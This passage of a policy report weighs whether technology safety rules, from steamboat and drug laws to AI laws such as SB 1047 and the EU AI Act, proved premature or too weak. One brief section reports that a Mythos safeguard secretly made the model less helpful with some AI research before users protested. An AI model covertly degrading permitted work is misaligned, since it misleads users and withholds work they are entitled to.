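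Counting overestimates can also mislead. Suppose an agency predicts that each of ten rules will cost $100 million. Nine cost $80 million and one costs $280 million. The agency overestimated the cost of nine rules, yet its forecast of the total was exactly right. A few rules that cost far more than predicted can outweigh many small overestimates, and a sample of 28 rules may not include any of these expensive exceptions.

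### Disasters too rare to measure

Surprises of this kind are a bigger problem when a rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe. Peltzman's data covered eight years after the 1962 law. If a drug disaster on the scale of thalidomide happens once in thirty years on average, there is a 76 per cent chance that eight years will pass without one even if the law does nothing. His estimate that the law cost $300 million to $400 million a year would then leave out the harm it was most meant to prevent. To offset that cost, the law would have to prevent a disaster worth $9 billion to $12 billion every thirty years, in the dollars of the time, and eight years of drug approvals cannot show whether it did.

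Measurement can find victims whom case histories miss. Everyone could see the children thalidomide had injured, but nobody could identify a patient who died because a company had not developed a drug. Peltzman's method is at least an attempt to count such patients. Case histories are more useful for rare disasters, because they can show how a rule works on the one occasion when it is needed. Kelsey's letters to the manufacturer are better evidence for the 1938 safety review than any average over years without a disaster.

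Researchers also need cases to compare, which they have for drug approvals because there are many drugs, diseases and countries. The American ban on supersonic flight covered one type of aircraft across the whole country, so more years of data would not have shown which aircraft it prevented. Researchers have to calculate the risk of nuclear accidents, as Rasmussen's team did, because they can't measure it. Any error in that calculation carries over to the estimate of what a safety rule saves.

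## Which signs could have told the two errors apart in advance

When regulators write a rule for a new technology, they can't yet know how it will turn out. Past cases can help them only if premature rules differed from weak ones in ways that people could see at the time. Hansen and Tickner compared four false alarms with one another, found few parallels in when and why people had believed in the danger, and concluded that each risk is unique. But comparing premature rules with weak and late ones is a fairer test of whether there were visible differences.

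### Fifteen rules side by side

The table leaves out the steamboat law of 1852, the radio law of 1927 and the drug law of 1938 because each replaced a weak law. Such replacements are almost always late, so counting them too would count the same failure twice. For premature and weak rules, the last column gives the years from adoption until the mistake was largely corrected; for late rules, it gives the years from a credible warning or example to the rule.

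| Year | Rule | What people feared | Verdict | Firmness | Years until corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1838 | US steamboat inspection | Boiler explosions | Too weak | High | 14 |
| 1865 | Red Flag Act, applied to light cars | Accidents, frightened horses | Premature | High | 31 |
| 1882 | British Electric Lighting Act | Local monopolies | Premature | Moderate | 6 |
| 1906 | US drug labelling | Harmful or mislabelled medicines | Too weak | High | 32 |
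| 1910 | US ship radio | Ships unable to call for help | Too weak | Moderate | 2 |
| 1912 | US radio licences | Interference | Too weak | High | 15 |
| 1926 | US aviation licences | Crashes | Late | High | 7 |
| 1958 | US control of all airspace | Mid-air collisions | Late | High | About 10 |
| 1962 | US proof that drugs work | Useless or unsafe medicines | About right | Low | None needed |
| 1966 | US car standards | Deaths in crashes | Late | High | About 25 |
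| 1970s | US rules for building reactors | Reactor accidents | Premature in part | Low | Still under revision |
| 1971 | US emergency cooling of reactors | Melted fuel | Too weak | Low | 8 |
| 1973 | US supersonic ban | Sonic booms | About right at first | Moderate | Still in force |
| 1976 | US recombinant DNA guidelines | Epidemics, cancer | Premature | High | 2.5 |
| 2011 | German reactor closures | Reactor accidents | Premature | High | Never |

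Five of these rules were premature, five too weak, three late and two about right. Weak and late rules outnumber premature ones eight to five, but some of the verdicts could reasonably change.

Suppose Peltzman was right that the 1962 drug law did more harm than good, and that the supersonic ban should count as premature because of its later years. Suppose also that the reactor cooling rules were about right because they protected the public. There are then seven premature rules and seven weak or late ones. If instead the rules for building reactors prevented enough accidents to justify their cost, and the terms of the Electric Lighting Act were reasonable, there are only three premature rules and eight weak or late ones. The premature share can therefore range from 20 to 47 per cent without changing any verdict of high firmness.

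The choice of cases matters about as much. Adding saccharin and food irradiation, the two accepted false alarms that concerned a technology, raises the share of premature cases from 33 to 41 per cent.

The five weak rules lasted between 2 and 32 years, with a median of 14. Regulators or legislators corrected three of the five premature rules after 2.5, 6 and 31 years, and have never fully corrected the other two. This gives little support to the idea that excessive rules are corrected faster. The 31-year figure, for the Red Flag Act, overstates the delay because petrol cars existed for only the last ten of those years.

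The two kinds of mistake differ more in what prompts their correction. Four of the five weak rules were corrected after an accident or a run of deaths. Congress replaced the fifth, the 1912 radio law, after a court ruling and a year of interference. A premature rule causes no accident to investigate, so someone has to argue for changing it.

### Whether the harm had already happened

Of the eight signs considered here, earlier harm in the same country separates the cases best. Governments made eight of the fifteen rules after the technology or product had already caused, in their own country, the kind of harm they feared, and none of those eight was premature. The other seven rules dealt with harm that was still a prediction, or that had happened only in tests, abroad or with a different technology, and five of them were premature.

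This pattern is partly circular, because following serious harm can be what makes a rule late. With the three late rules excluded, none of the five rules that followed harm was premature, compared with five of the seven that anticipated it. If this sign were unrelated to whether a rule was premature, a split this extreme in the expected direction would occur by chance about 2.7 per cent of the time.

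The exceptions are the emergency cooling rules and the supersonic ban. The cooling rules anticipated a real danger but were too weak. The ban came before any civil supersonic airliner was in service, but the government had already measured people's reactions to sonic booms over Oklahoma City.

The result also depends on how one classifies a few ambiguous cases. When the Red Flag Act passed in 1865, traction engines had already caused some fatal accidents, but light cars did not yet exist. If the Act counts as a response to earlier harm, the probability of such a split arising by chance rises from 2.7 to 12 per cent. Germany's nuclear closures are also hard to classify, because the accident that prompted them happened in Japan.

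Saccharin and food irradiation fit the pattern, since the evidence against both came from animals. But predictions of harm can be right, as when chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer. Governments often fail to act on such predictions, and the table leaves out dangers that had no rule. The sign may therefore partly reflect which predictions led to rules.

### What a test could have settled

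Cheap tests were available before both kinds of mistake. Before 1865, anyone could have led horses past a steam engine with and without a red flag. An earlier meeting of infection specialists could have shown NIH that its 1976 guidelines were too strict for most experiments. Among the rules that were too weak, the 1906 drug law did not require the simple animal test that would have exposed the poison in Massengill's medicine. The 1838 steamboat law was weak even though the Franklin Institute had already blown up boilers and reported its findings.

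Whether regulators had looked at test results is a more useful sign than whether a test was available, since availability doesn't indicate which mistake they will make. The 1852 steamboat law drew on earlier knowledge of boilers, and the supersonic ban followed a six-month trial. Both rules worked fairly well at first.

A test may not settle the question. Toxicologists usually check a food by giving animals far more of a suspected poison than people would eat. Hansen and Tickner report that this failed for irradiated food because the animals refused to eat food that had received high doses of radiation. The FDA later reviewed more than 400 studies and found only five sound enough to support safety on their own. With saccharin, the tests on rats misled regulators.

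They conclude that more research could not have prevented any of the four false alarms they studied. Their conclusion is convincing for saccharin but less so for the 1976 influenza programme, because a study of six volunteers had already suggested that the virus was mild.

### Slow harms and permanent ones

Boiler explosions and plane crashes are obvious at once, and the rules against them in the table were weak or late. The recombinant DNA guidelines and the rules for building reactors were partly meant to prevent cancers that might take decades to appear, and they were premature at least in part. So were the restrictions on saccharin and irradiated food. These cases are not enough to show that fears about slow harms are usually exaggerated.

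Cases outside the table show the opposite pattern. Asbestos also takes decades to kill, and governments ignored warnings about it for most of a century. Slow harm makes it hard to learn whether a warning is right, which can prolong either mistake. But correction can be slow even when the harm is immediate, as it was with the boilers that kept exploding for fourteen years under the 1838 law.

Knowing whether people can undo a harm is no better for telling the two errors apart. Economic models support early rules against harm that people could not stop once they recognised it, such as an escaped microbe or a large release of radiation. Four rules in the table were aimed at dangers of this kind. Three were at least partly premature, and the cooling rules were too weak. This is consistent with the models, since they support protection even against disasters that will probably not happen. An irreversible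 danger is therefore a reason to accept more premature rules, but it does not indicate that a particular rule will prove necessary.

Whether a rule can be undone was visible in advance, and it has a clearer effect on how serious a mistake will be, though not on how likely the mistake is. NIH could lower its containment levels and let laboratories resume work, but Germany cannot easily restore a reactor after dismantling it.

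### Designs, rivals and substitutes

A rule can specify a design or procedure, such as a person walking ahead of a vehicle, or a result, such as a boiler that withstands a certain pressure. The Red Flag Act and the recombinant DNA guidelines, which prescribed airlocks and showers, were design rules that were judged premature. But the 1910 ship radio law, which was too weak, also prescribed equipment and staff. British lifeboat rules also became too weak as ships grew.

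Rules that target results are better than rules that target designs only if someone can measure the results. The 1838 steamboat law required sound boilers but gave inspectors no way to test them. The 1852 law added a test. In 1973 the FAA limited aircraft speed because pilots could not measure the sonic boom on the ground, but the limit became too strict once engineers could predict where a boom would reach. A design rule is therefore likely to go out of date as the technology changes, and it can become too strict or too weak.

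A rival industry's support for a strict rule is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but the cases in this report do not justify assuming that the rule is excessive. The best example of rivals shaping a rule is American radio after 1927, when established broadcasters supported licensing that kept newcomers out. The Red Flag Act is a much weaker example than its reputation suggests, because the 1865 debates contain little sign of lobbying by railways. The scientists who used recombinant DNA asked for the limits on it themselves. Airlines wanted federal licences partly to exclude careless competitors, yet those licences were about as strict as they should have been.

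Influence from the regulated industry seems at least as important a sign. Steamboat owners paid their own inspectors under the 1838 law, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote the reactors it licensed. Both systems were too weak. But the Commerce Department also promoted aviation while regulating it, and its licensing rules worked reasonably well.

Substitutes mainly affect how much harm a wrong decision does. Diabetics could use animal insulin while biologists argued about recombinant DNA. Hansen and Tickner make the same point about irradiated food, since better hygiene could also reduce contamination. They add that cheap saccharin had discouraged companies from developing more expensive sweeteners, so restricting it encouraged new ones. But a substitute has to be safe. Coal was available to replace German nuclear power, and it made the closures more harmful, which officials could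 have foreseen in 2011.

### Who could change the rule

An agency's power to revise a rule by itself achieves little unless someone has a reason to use it. The recombinant DNA guidelines fit the expectation that such rules are easier to correct than rules that need a new law. So does the saccharin label, which Congress required and did not repeal until 2000, 23 years later. But Congress repaired the ship radio law in two years, while the FAA left the supersonic ban in place for half a century despite having the power to change it, and the FDA took 15 years to begin allowing irradiated food again.

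McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that made revision routine. They used the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that committed in advance to reconsider a policy from scratch and systematically gathered new evidence for that review. They collected 32 initiatives from government orders, a survey of agencies' reports and suggestions from lawyers and officials. Most were in environmental, health or safety regulation.

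They first removed initiatives that had not led to substantive changes or that they could not confirm had happened, which eliminated more than half. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that any agency had kept one. They then removed programmes that changed rules without gathering evidence or gathered evidence without changing rules. For example, the federal road safety agency had published studies of how well its standards worked, but staff did not know of any case where it had used them to adjust a standard.

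Five of the 32 programmes remained, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, drugs already on the market, human nutrition and animal nutrition. McCray and colleagues counted programmes rather than rules and collected them informally, so this fraction doesn't measure the share of American rules with planned revision. That share could be much lower, since the researchers were looking for good examples.

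The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress added five-yearly reviews of standards to the Clean Air Act in 1977, as a last-minute detail. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often missed the deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued, but it completed reviews for all six main pollutants. It tightened some standards and relaxed others, so the reviews could correct either kind of mistake. The limits on particles changed most. They at first covered all airborne particles, but research showed that small ones did more harm, so the agency switched to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5.

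The scheduled reviews also gave researchers a reason to produce evidence. Congress paid for a ten-year programme of research on particles for the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that people have little reason to fund studies of a rule's assumptions when everyone treats the rule as permanent. This may help explain why the supersonic ban survived so long without a proposal to change it.

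In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. Congress imposed the more prominent arrangements on the agencies. It required the air pollution reviews and, after a dispute over faulty cargo doors on the DC-10 airliner, made the National Transportation Safety Board independent. By the time of the study, the board had made over 10,000 safety recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities had adopted more than 80 per cent of them.

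Agencies have some good reasons to resist regular revision. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. A requirement that may soon disappear is also harder to enforce. Even companies that dislike a rule may prefer it to one that keeps changing, because they have to plan investments around it.

### What happens to review dates

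The best later evidence on review dates comes from Britain, where a 2015 law generally requires ministers to review regulations that affect business within five years. The Regulatory Policy Committee, the independent body that scrutinises these reviews, reported in *Is regulation working as intended?* (2021) that departments completed 72 per cent of them on time between 2016 and 2018. The figure then fell below 40 per cent over two years, partly because of the covid pandemic. Even properly completed reviews very rarely led to changes. The environment department had missed or completed late all 49 of its due reviews, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*.

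The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Lack of government action could be leaving ineffective or out-of-date regulation* (2024) reports that about a third of completed reviews recommended revising the regulation. Some recommended extending it. For example, a review of compulsory microchips for dogs proposed adding cats. If 40 per cent of reviews are on time and a third of those recommend a change, only about 13 per cent of rules will get a timely recommendation to change. The figure is rough because the two percentages come from different years. Departments may also ignore the recommendation.

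The committee also compared 30 reviews with the more than 140 new regulations it had assessed since December 2020. This comparison overstates the shortfall, because few of the new regulations were due for review by 2024.

More recently, outside pressure has had some effect. After the committee began publishing each department's backlog, the number of overdue reviews fell from more than 80 in April 2025 to 47 that December. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026), it was still 47 in May 2026 because new reviews were becoming overdue while departments worked on old ones. Completing more reviews would also solve only part of the problem. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *From review to reform* (2026) describes many cases in which a review made a well-supported recommendation and nobody acted on it.

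In *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, Bennear and Wiener (2021) note that every US president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but that progress has been slow. They partly blame a mismatch between the purposes of the reviews and the institutions that carry them out. For example, an agency may be well placed to improve its own rule but a poor judge of whether the rule should exist.

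A stronger review date makes a rule expire unless someone renews it. The US health department adopted such a scheme for its regulations in January 2021, but opponents sued before it took effect. The Federal Register records that the department withdrew it in 2022. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) announced expiry dates for some energy rules. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department withdrew this version in July after critical comments, although a parallel proposal remained open.

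Several Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules will expire on 8 January 2027 unless the agency extends them, and some future rules will last no more than five years, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates*. Nobody yet knows whether these expiry dates will remove mainly outdated rules or useful ones.

If officials do nothing, a rule with a review date stays in force even if it was premature, while a rule with an expiry date lapses even if it was good. Departments often miss their reviews, so this default could matter more than the date chosen. Expiry is therefore safer for a rule against a small or reversible harm than for one against a rare disaster.

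### How much weight the signs can bear

The closest earlier test is Allan Mazur's study of 31 public warnings. According to *Resources*, warnings were more likely to prove valid if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more likely to prove valid if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference.

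The rules in this comparison fit the first of Mazur's findings only loosely. Scientists and engineers gave early and correct warnings about boilers, car interiors and reactor cooling. But distinguished biologists also raised the alarm over recombinant DNA, and the case against saccharin came from ordinary laboratory research. Mazur acknowledged an important exception in the other direction, Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT as a writer rather than a working researcher, and did so soon after the scares over cranberries and thalidomide.

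Mazur's method and the comparison of the fifteen rules both risk finding signs that separate the cases only by chance. Mazur's research plan, recorded in the grants database Grantome, was to judge the warnings with hindsight and then search them for distinguishing features. A search in that order will probably find something. If eight useless, independent signs each had a 2.7 per cent chance of separating the cases as well as prior harm does, the chance that at least one would do so is about 19 per cent. Eight yes-or-no signs can also combine in 256 ways, so fifteen rules are too few to show how the signs work together.

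The rules are also famous, and several are related. Three concern nuclear reactors, and two come from early radio. The obscure cases that might contradict the pattern are missing. A review in the journal Choice, quoted on the publisher's page for Mazur's book, noted that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that attracted little attention and later proved true.

Of the eight signs examined, only whether harm had already occurred helps predict which error is more likely, and it deserves modest weight. Excluding the late rules, all five premature rules addressed harm that was only predicted, as did two of the other seven. Taken literally, these counts multiply the odds that a rule is premature by 3.5 when the harm is only predicted. Because the sample is small and this sign was picked from eight, it seems unwise to do more than double the odds.

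Suppose someone starts with a one-in-three chance that a new rule is premature, which is odds of 1 to 2. If the harm is only predicted, doubling the odds raises the chance to 50 per cent. If the technology has already done such harm, halving the odds lowers the chance to 20 per cent. The starting chance is as uncertain as the adjustment. For a predicted harm, a starting chance of 20 per cent rises to only 33 per cent, while one of 47 per cent rises to 64 per cent.

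The other signs should not change this estimate, but some should affect how a regulator writes the rule. If a cheap test is available, it is worth running before deciding how strict the rule should be. A mistake is likely to last longer or cost more if the rule prescribes a design or would be hard to reverse. A review date should shorten a mistake's expected life only if someone outside the agency can force the review, as courts did with American air pollution standards.

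## Early AI safety rules and whether the record applies to them

Most laws on the safety of advanced AI have applied for less than two years, too short a time to judge them. Two earlier precautions are easier to examine. In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model, and in 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill that the governor vetoed. Neither was a binding rule in force, so they are only loosely comparable to the fifteen rules discussed earlier.

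### GPT-2 and the models that followed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and phishing. It published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model and its training code. OpenAI called this an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

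OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. Outside researchers tested the model in the meantime. In one group of readers, 72 per cent found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of GPT-2's articles. Another team showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

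Software for detecting machine-written text offered little protection. OpenAI's detector was about 95 per cent accurate. If one article in a hundred is machine-written, and the detector is equally accurate on human and machine writing, people will have written 84 per cent of the articles it flags. OpenAI thought a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate, which would reduce that share to about 9 per cent.

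OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full GPT-2 model, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The restriction probably did little to prevent misuse, since more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August and other developers released larger models before November. No known wave of misuse followed the full release either.

The restriction on GPT-2 was therefore premature, but it did little harm and lasted nine months, and OpenAI reviewed it on time. The fear behind it proved correct for later models, which made convincing fake text cheap to produce.

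In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and attributed that caution to an old belief that AI would become transformative in one sudden jump. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release, rejected this account. He said the company had released the model in steps and learned from each one, and that none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump. He worried that OpenAI was now demanding overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would slow down. Brundage is more convincing, because a precaution with little downside can be sensible against an uncertain harm even if the harm never comes.

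Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave another reason for the experiment. He told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle risky research and had to create them where none existed.

No major developer withheld a model as too dangerous again until April 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. Anthropic then limited its Mythos model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers found them. The evidence of danger was much stronger than in 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. However, the simulated targets had very weak defences, and security experts disagreed about how much difference the model made.

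By late July Anthropic had released a public version with safeguards. One safeguard secretly made the model less helpful with some AI research, and according to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic quickly changed it after users protested. The critic Gary Marcus called the episode a repeat of GPT-2 and accused Anthropic of manipulating the media (Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*). The comparison is unfair in one respect, because an outside body had measured what Mythos could do. It is unclear whether the delay prevented any attacks, because nobody knows which flaws criminals would have found first.

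### SB 1047 and its moving threshold

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would have needed a written safety plan, the ability to shut a model down completely, and a yearly audit by an outside firm. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage.

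The number of operations used to train a model and the cost of training are easy to measure before anyone knows what the model can do, but they measure inputs to training rather than danger. Fixed thresholds for either also go out of date. As computing gets cheaper, more models exceed a fixed number of operations, while fewer models of a given size exceed a fixed cost.

Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the price of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. If the price falls at a steady rate, it would drop below $100 million after about sixteen months, and from then on the cost test would determine which models the bill covers.

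| Year | Price of 10^26 operations | Operations needed for the bill to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $81 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 2029 | $31 million | 3.2 × 10^26 |

The bill covered a model only if it met both the operations threshold and the cost threshold. A state agency could have reset the operations threshold from 2027, but lowering it would not have brought models that cost less than $100 million back under the bill. The bill also raised the cost threshold each year with inflation, which would have exempted slightly more models.

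The newest models would still have been covered, because the cost of training the most expensive one has risen roughly tenfold since 2023 (Poleg, *The price of the frontier*). Cheaper models would have escaped, even if they were as capable as those that worried legislators in 2024. That gap is serious if the danger is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because the ability becomes more widely available as it gets cheaper. It matters less if the main danger comes from abilities that nobody has seen before. An early draft also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold, but legislators removed that clause.

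The threshold in the European Union's AI Act becomes stricter as models grow, whereas British lifeboat rules became too weak as ships grew. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, regardless of what the training cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A rule meant for a few exceptional models could therefore soon cover many ordinary ones.

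Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that small specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill applied strict standards even to the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted a law based on evidence about what AI systems could do. But he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

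The bill never took effect, so it cannot receive one of the five verdicts. Its threshold was poorly designed, but that does not show whether its safety duties would have been excessive. California passed a milder law a year later. The absence of a known AI catastrophe in that year is very weak evidence that the stronger bill was unnecessary.

### The laws now in force or due

The laws that followed rely much more on disclosure.

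| Law | Applies from | Main targets | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Strictest duties above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
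| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A revenue threshold does not go out of date as chips get cheaper, but it can miss a small company with a dangerous model.

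The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. Most of those rules were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Such a delay can avoid a premature rule, but it leaves people unprotected if the danger is real. The rules it would postpone address harms such as discrimination more than the catastrophes that the American state laws mainly address, so the two parts of the Act may eventually be judged differently.

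The state laws mostly target harm that is predicted but has not yet happened. California's definition of a catastrophic risk, for example, requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Under the rough method based on the fifteen rules, targeting predicted harm raises the chance that such a law is premature from one in three to about one in two.

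A premature disclosure rule is a much smaller mistake than a premature ban. To use invented figures, suppose the state laws cost developers $100 million a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 billion. The laws would be worth having if they lowered the yearly chance of that catastrophe by more than one percentage point. For a $100 billion catastrophe, the threshold would be a tenth of a point. Whether to adopt a rule therefore depends on its cost and the harm it might prevent, as well as on the chance that it is premature.

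The laws could also be too weak. California requires a large developer to publish a framework and can fine it up to $1 million for each failure to follow that framework, but mostly lets the developer decide how much to promise, so a company with a vague framework has little to violate. The 1838 steamboat law was also vague, until a pressure test for boilers fixed the problem. Regulators don't yet have an equivalent test for AI, since a model that passes today's safety tests may still be dangerous.

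Illinois's audits could help if the auditors are competent and independent. SB 1047 would have let developers hire their own auditors, much as steamboat owners paid their own inspectors. If Illinois developers can also hire their own auditors, they will have a reason to prefer lenient ones.

Incident reports are the most promising part of these laws, because they can reveal a weakness before it causes a disaster. But they will help only if an agency has the staff to study them and warn other developers. Nobody did this kind of work for nuclear plants before Three Mile Island.

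The laws also differ in how easily officials can correct them. The European Commission can itself change the 10^25 threshold, and must review the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Legislators don't have to act on these recommendations, and British ministers have often ignored the findings of such reviews.

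### Whether to wait for better evidence

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that good policy needs evidence, but they disagree about what to do when it is missing. Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, want evidence to inform policy and policy to produce more evidence. They recommend more transparency from companies, testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and legal protection for outside researchers who look for faults. These recommendations call for action, and each may need a rule.

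In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn that a high standard of proof can become an excuse for delay. AI companies control much of the information about their models and can decide what to study, as tobacco and oil companies once did. Casper and colleagues propose starting with rules that make risks visible, such as requiring companies to register models, document them and give outsiders access. Both papers support early disclosure rules. They differ more over restrictions on what companies may build or release, where Casper and colleagues are less willing to wait for proof.

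According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026), AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so governments may adopt useless measures if they act early and be unprepared if they wait. The report calls this an "evidence dilemma". It is Collingridge's dilemma applied to AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) adds the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change.

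The economist John Cochrane rejects early regulation more firmly. In *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax* (2024), he argues that people have never foreseen the social effects of a new technology well enough to regulate them in advance. On this view, early rules are guesses, and governments should respond to problems as they appear. The recombinant DNA guidelines and the application of the Red Flag Act to light cars support his argument. But in American car design, waiting for problems to appear led to many deaths. Waiting does little damage only when the first serious harm is small and officials respond quickly.

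A milder version of Cochrane's position is that governments should regulate what people do with a technology rather than the technology itself. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* cites the railways as an example, claiming that governments regulated rates and worker safety but not tracks and switches. But in 1893 Congress required American trains to have automatic couplers and power brakes, and rules for boilers, cars and aircraft also specified equipment. Some of the most successful safety rules regulated the machine because that was the easiest way to prevent the harm.

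Others oppose regulation because they fear losing a race. In 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that moving fast does not secure a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If capabilities spread that quickly, a country gives up safety for an advantage that soon disappears. But rapid spread also weakens the case for strict rules in one country, since a dangerous capability may soon be available elsewhere, and it better supports rules that several countries share.

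Another objection is that the American states may each write different rules. Londono (2026), of the Cato Institute, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* for a single federal law to replace them. The steamboat record also supports uniform rules, because captains could choose the most lenient inspector along a river. But a weak federal law that overrode the states would remove the chance to compare different approaches, and it might stay in place for years, since Congress took 14 years to correct the 1838 Act.

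### Whether AI belongs with the earlier technologies

A base rate drawn from rules for boilers, cars and reactors is useful for AI only if AI resembles those technologies in the ways that made the rules succeed or fail. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with four technologies that people often propose as models for AI governance. The first four rows below simplify that comparison. The last row, which is not from the study, applies the same headings to frontier AI.

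| Technology | Serious safety or security risk | Hard for newcomers to develop | Physical things to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | Not at first | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Yes for the newest models | Chips, but not finished models |

Vermeer concludes that the right comparison depends on how AI develops. If dangerous models need scarce chips, governments could borrow from nuclear controls, which track materials that are hard to hide. If the risks stay small, voluntary standards like the internet's may be enough. The hardest case is a dangerous model that almost anyone can build. The American government faced a similar problem when it tried to restrict exports of encryption software, and it failed because people could copy the software and publish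 the methods. Vermeer thinks shared norms among researchers might work better for such models, as they did for recombinant DNA.

Such norms need agreement about the danger. The molecular biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 were a fairly small group with a narrow technical question. When scientists called for another moratorium in 2019, after a Chinese researcher had created genetically edited babies, the ethical questions were broader and leading scientists disagreed. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, but developers, including some who had signed it, ignored it. Vermeer adds that an incident that made the danger obvious might change this.

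Nuclear technology is the most common comparison for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use it. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI is useful across the economy, spreads as software and comes mostly from private companies. Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. For example, the Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. A proposal that locks in one country's lead in AI might fail for the same reason, even though the technologies differ.

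This defence is reasonable, but the review was likely to find the analogy useful because Hatz included only works that drew recommendations for AI from the nuclear case. The works also disagree with one another. Hatz describes one that finds that investment in safety can increase the risk in a race, because developers respond by deploying less mature systems sooner. That would be a countervailing risk of safety rules, although the finding comes from a theoretical model, not from observation.

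There are four main reasons to doubt that the older cases apply to AI, and the clearest is that AI changes faster. The five weak rules in the comparison took a median of 14 years to correct. The threshold in SB 1047 would have started to go out of date in less than two years, and only seven years separate GPT-2 from Mythos. At the historical pace, a legislature would correct an AI law only after the models it was written for had fallen out of use.

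A single verdict on "AI regulation" would be meaningless because AI has so many uses, but laws aimed at particular harms, such as help with biological weapons, can be judged separately. Nuclear power also needed separate verdicts for accidents, waste and weapons. AI's generality will still make the drawbacks of these laws harder to estimate, because restricting a general-purpose model also affects uses unrelated to the danger.

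Some harm from AI may be irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall every copy. Economic models support early restriction in such cases, even though many of the restrictions will prove unnecessary. Only four of the fifteen older rules concerned irreversible harm, so the record offers little guidance on how often such restrictions prove unnecessary.

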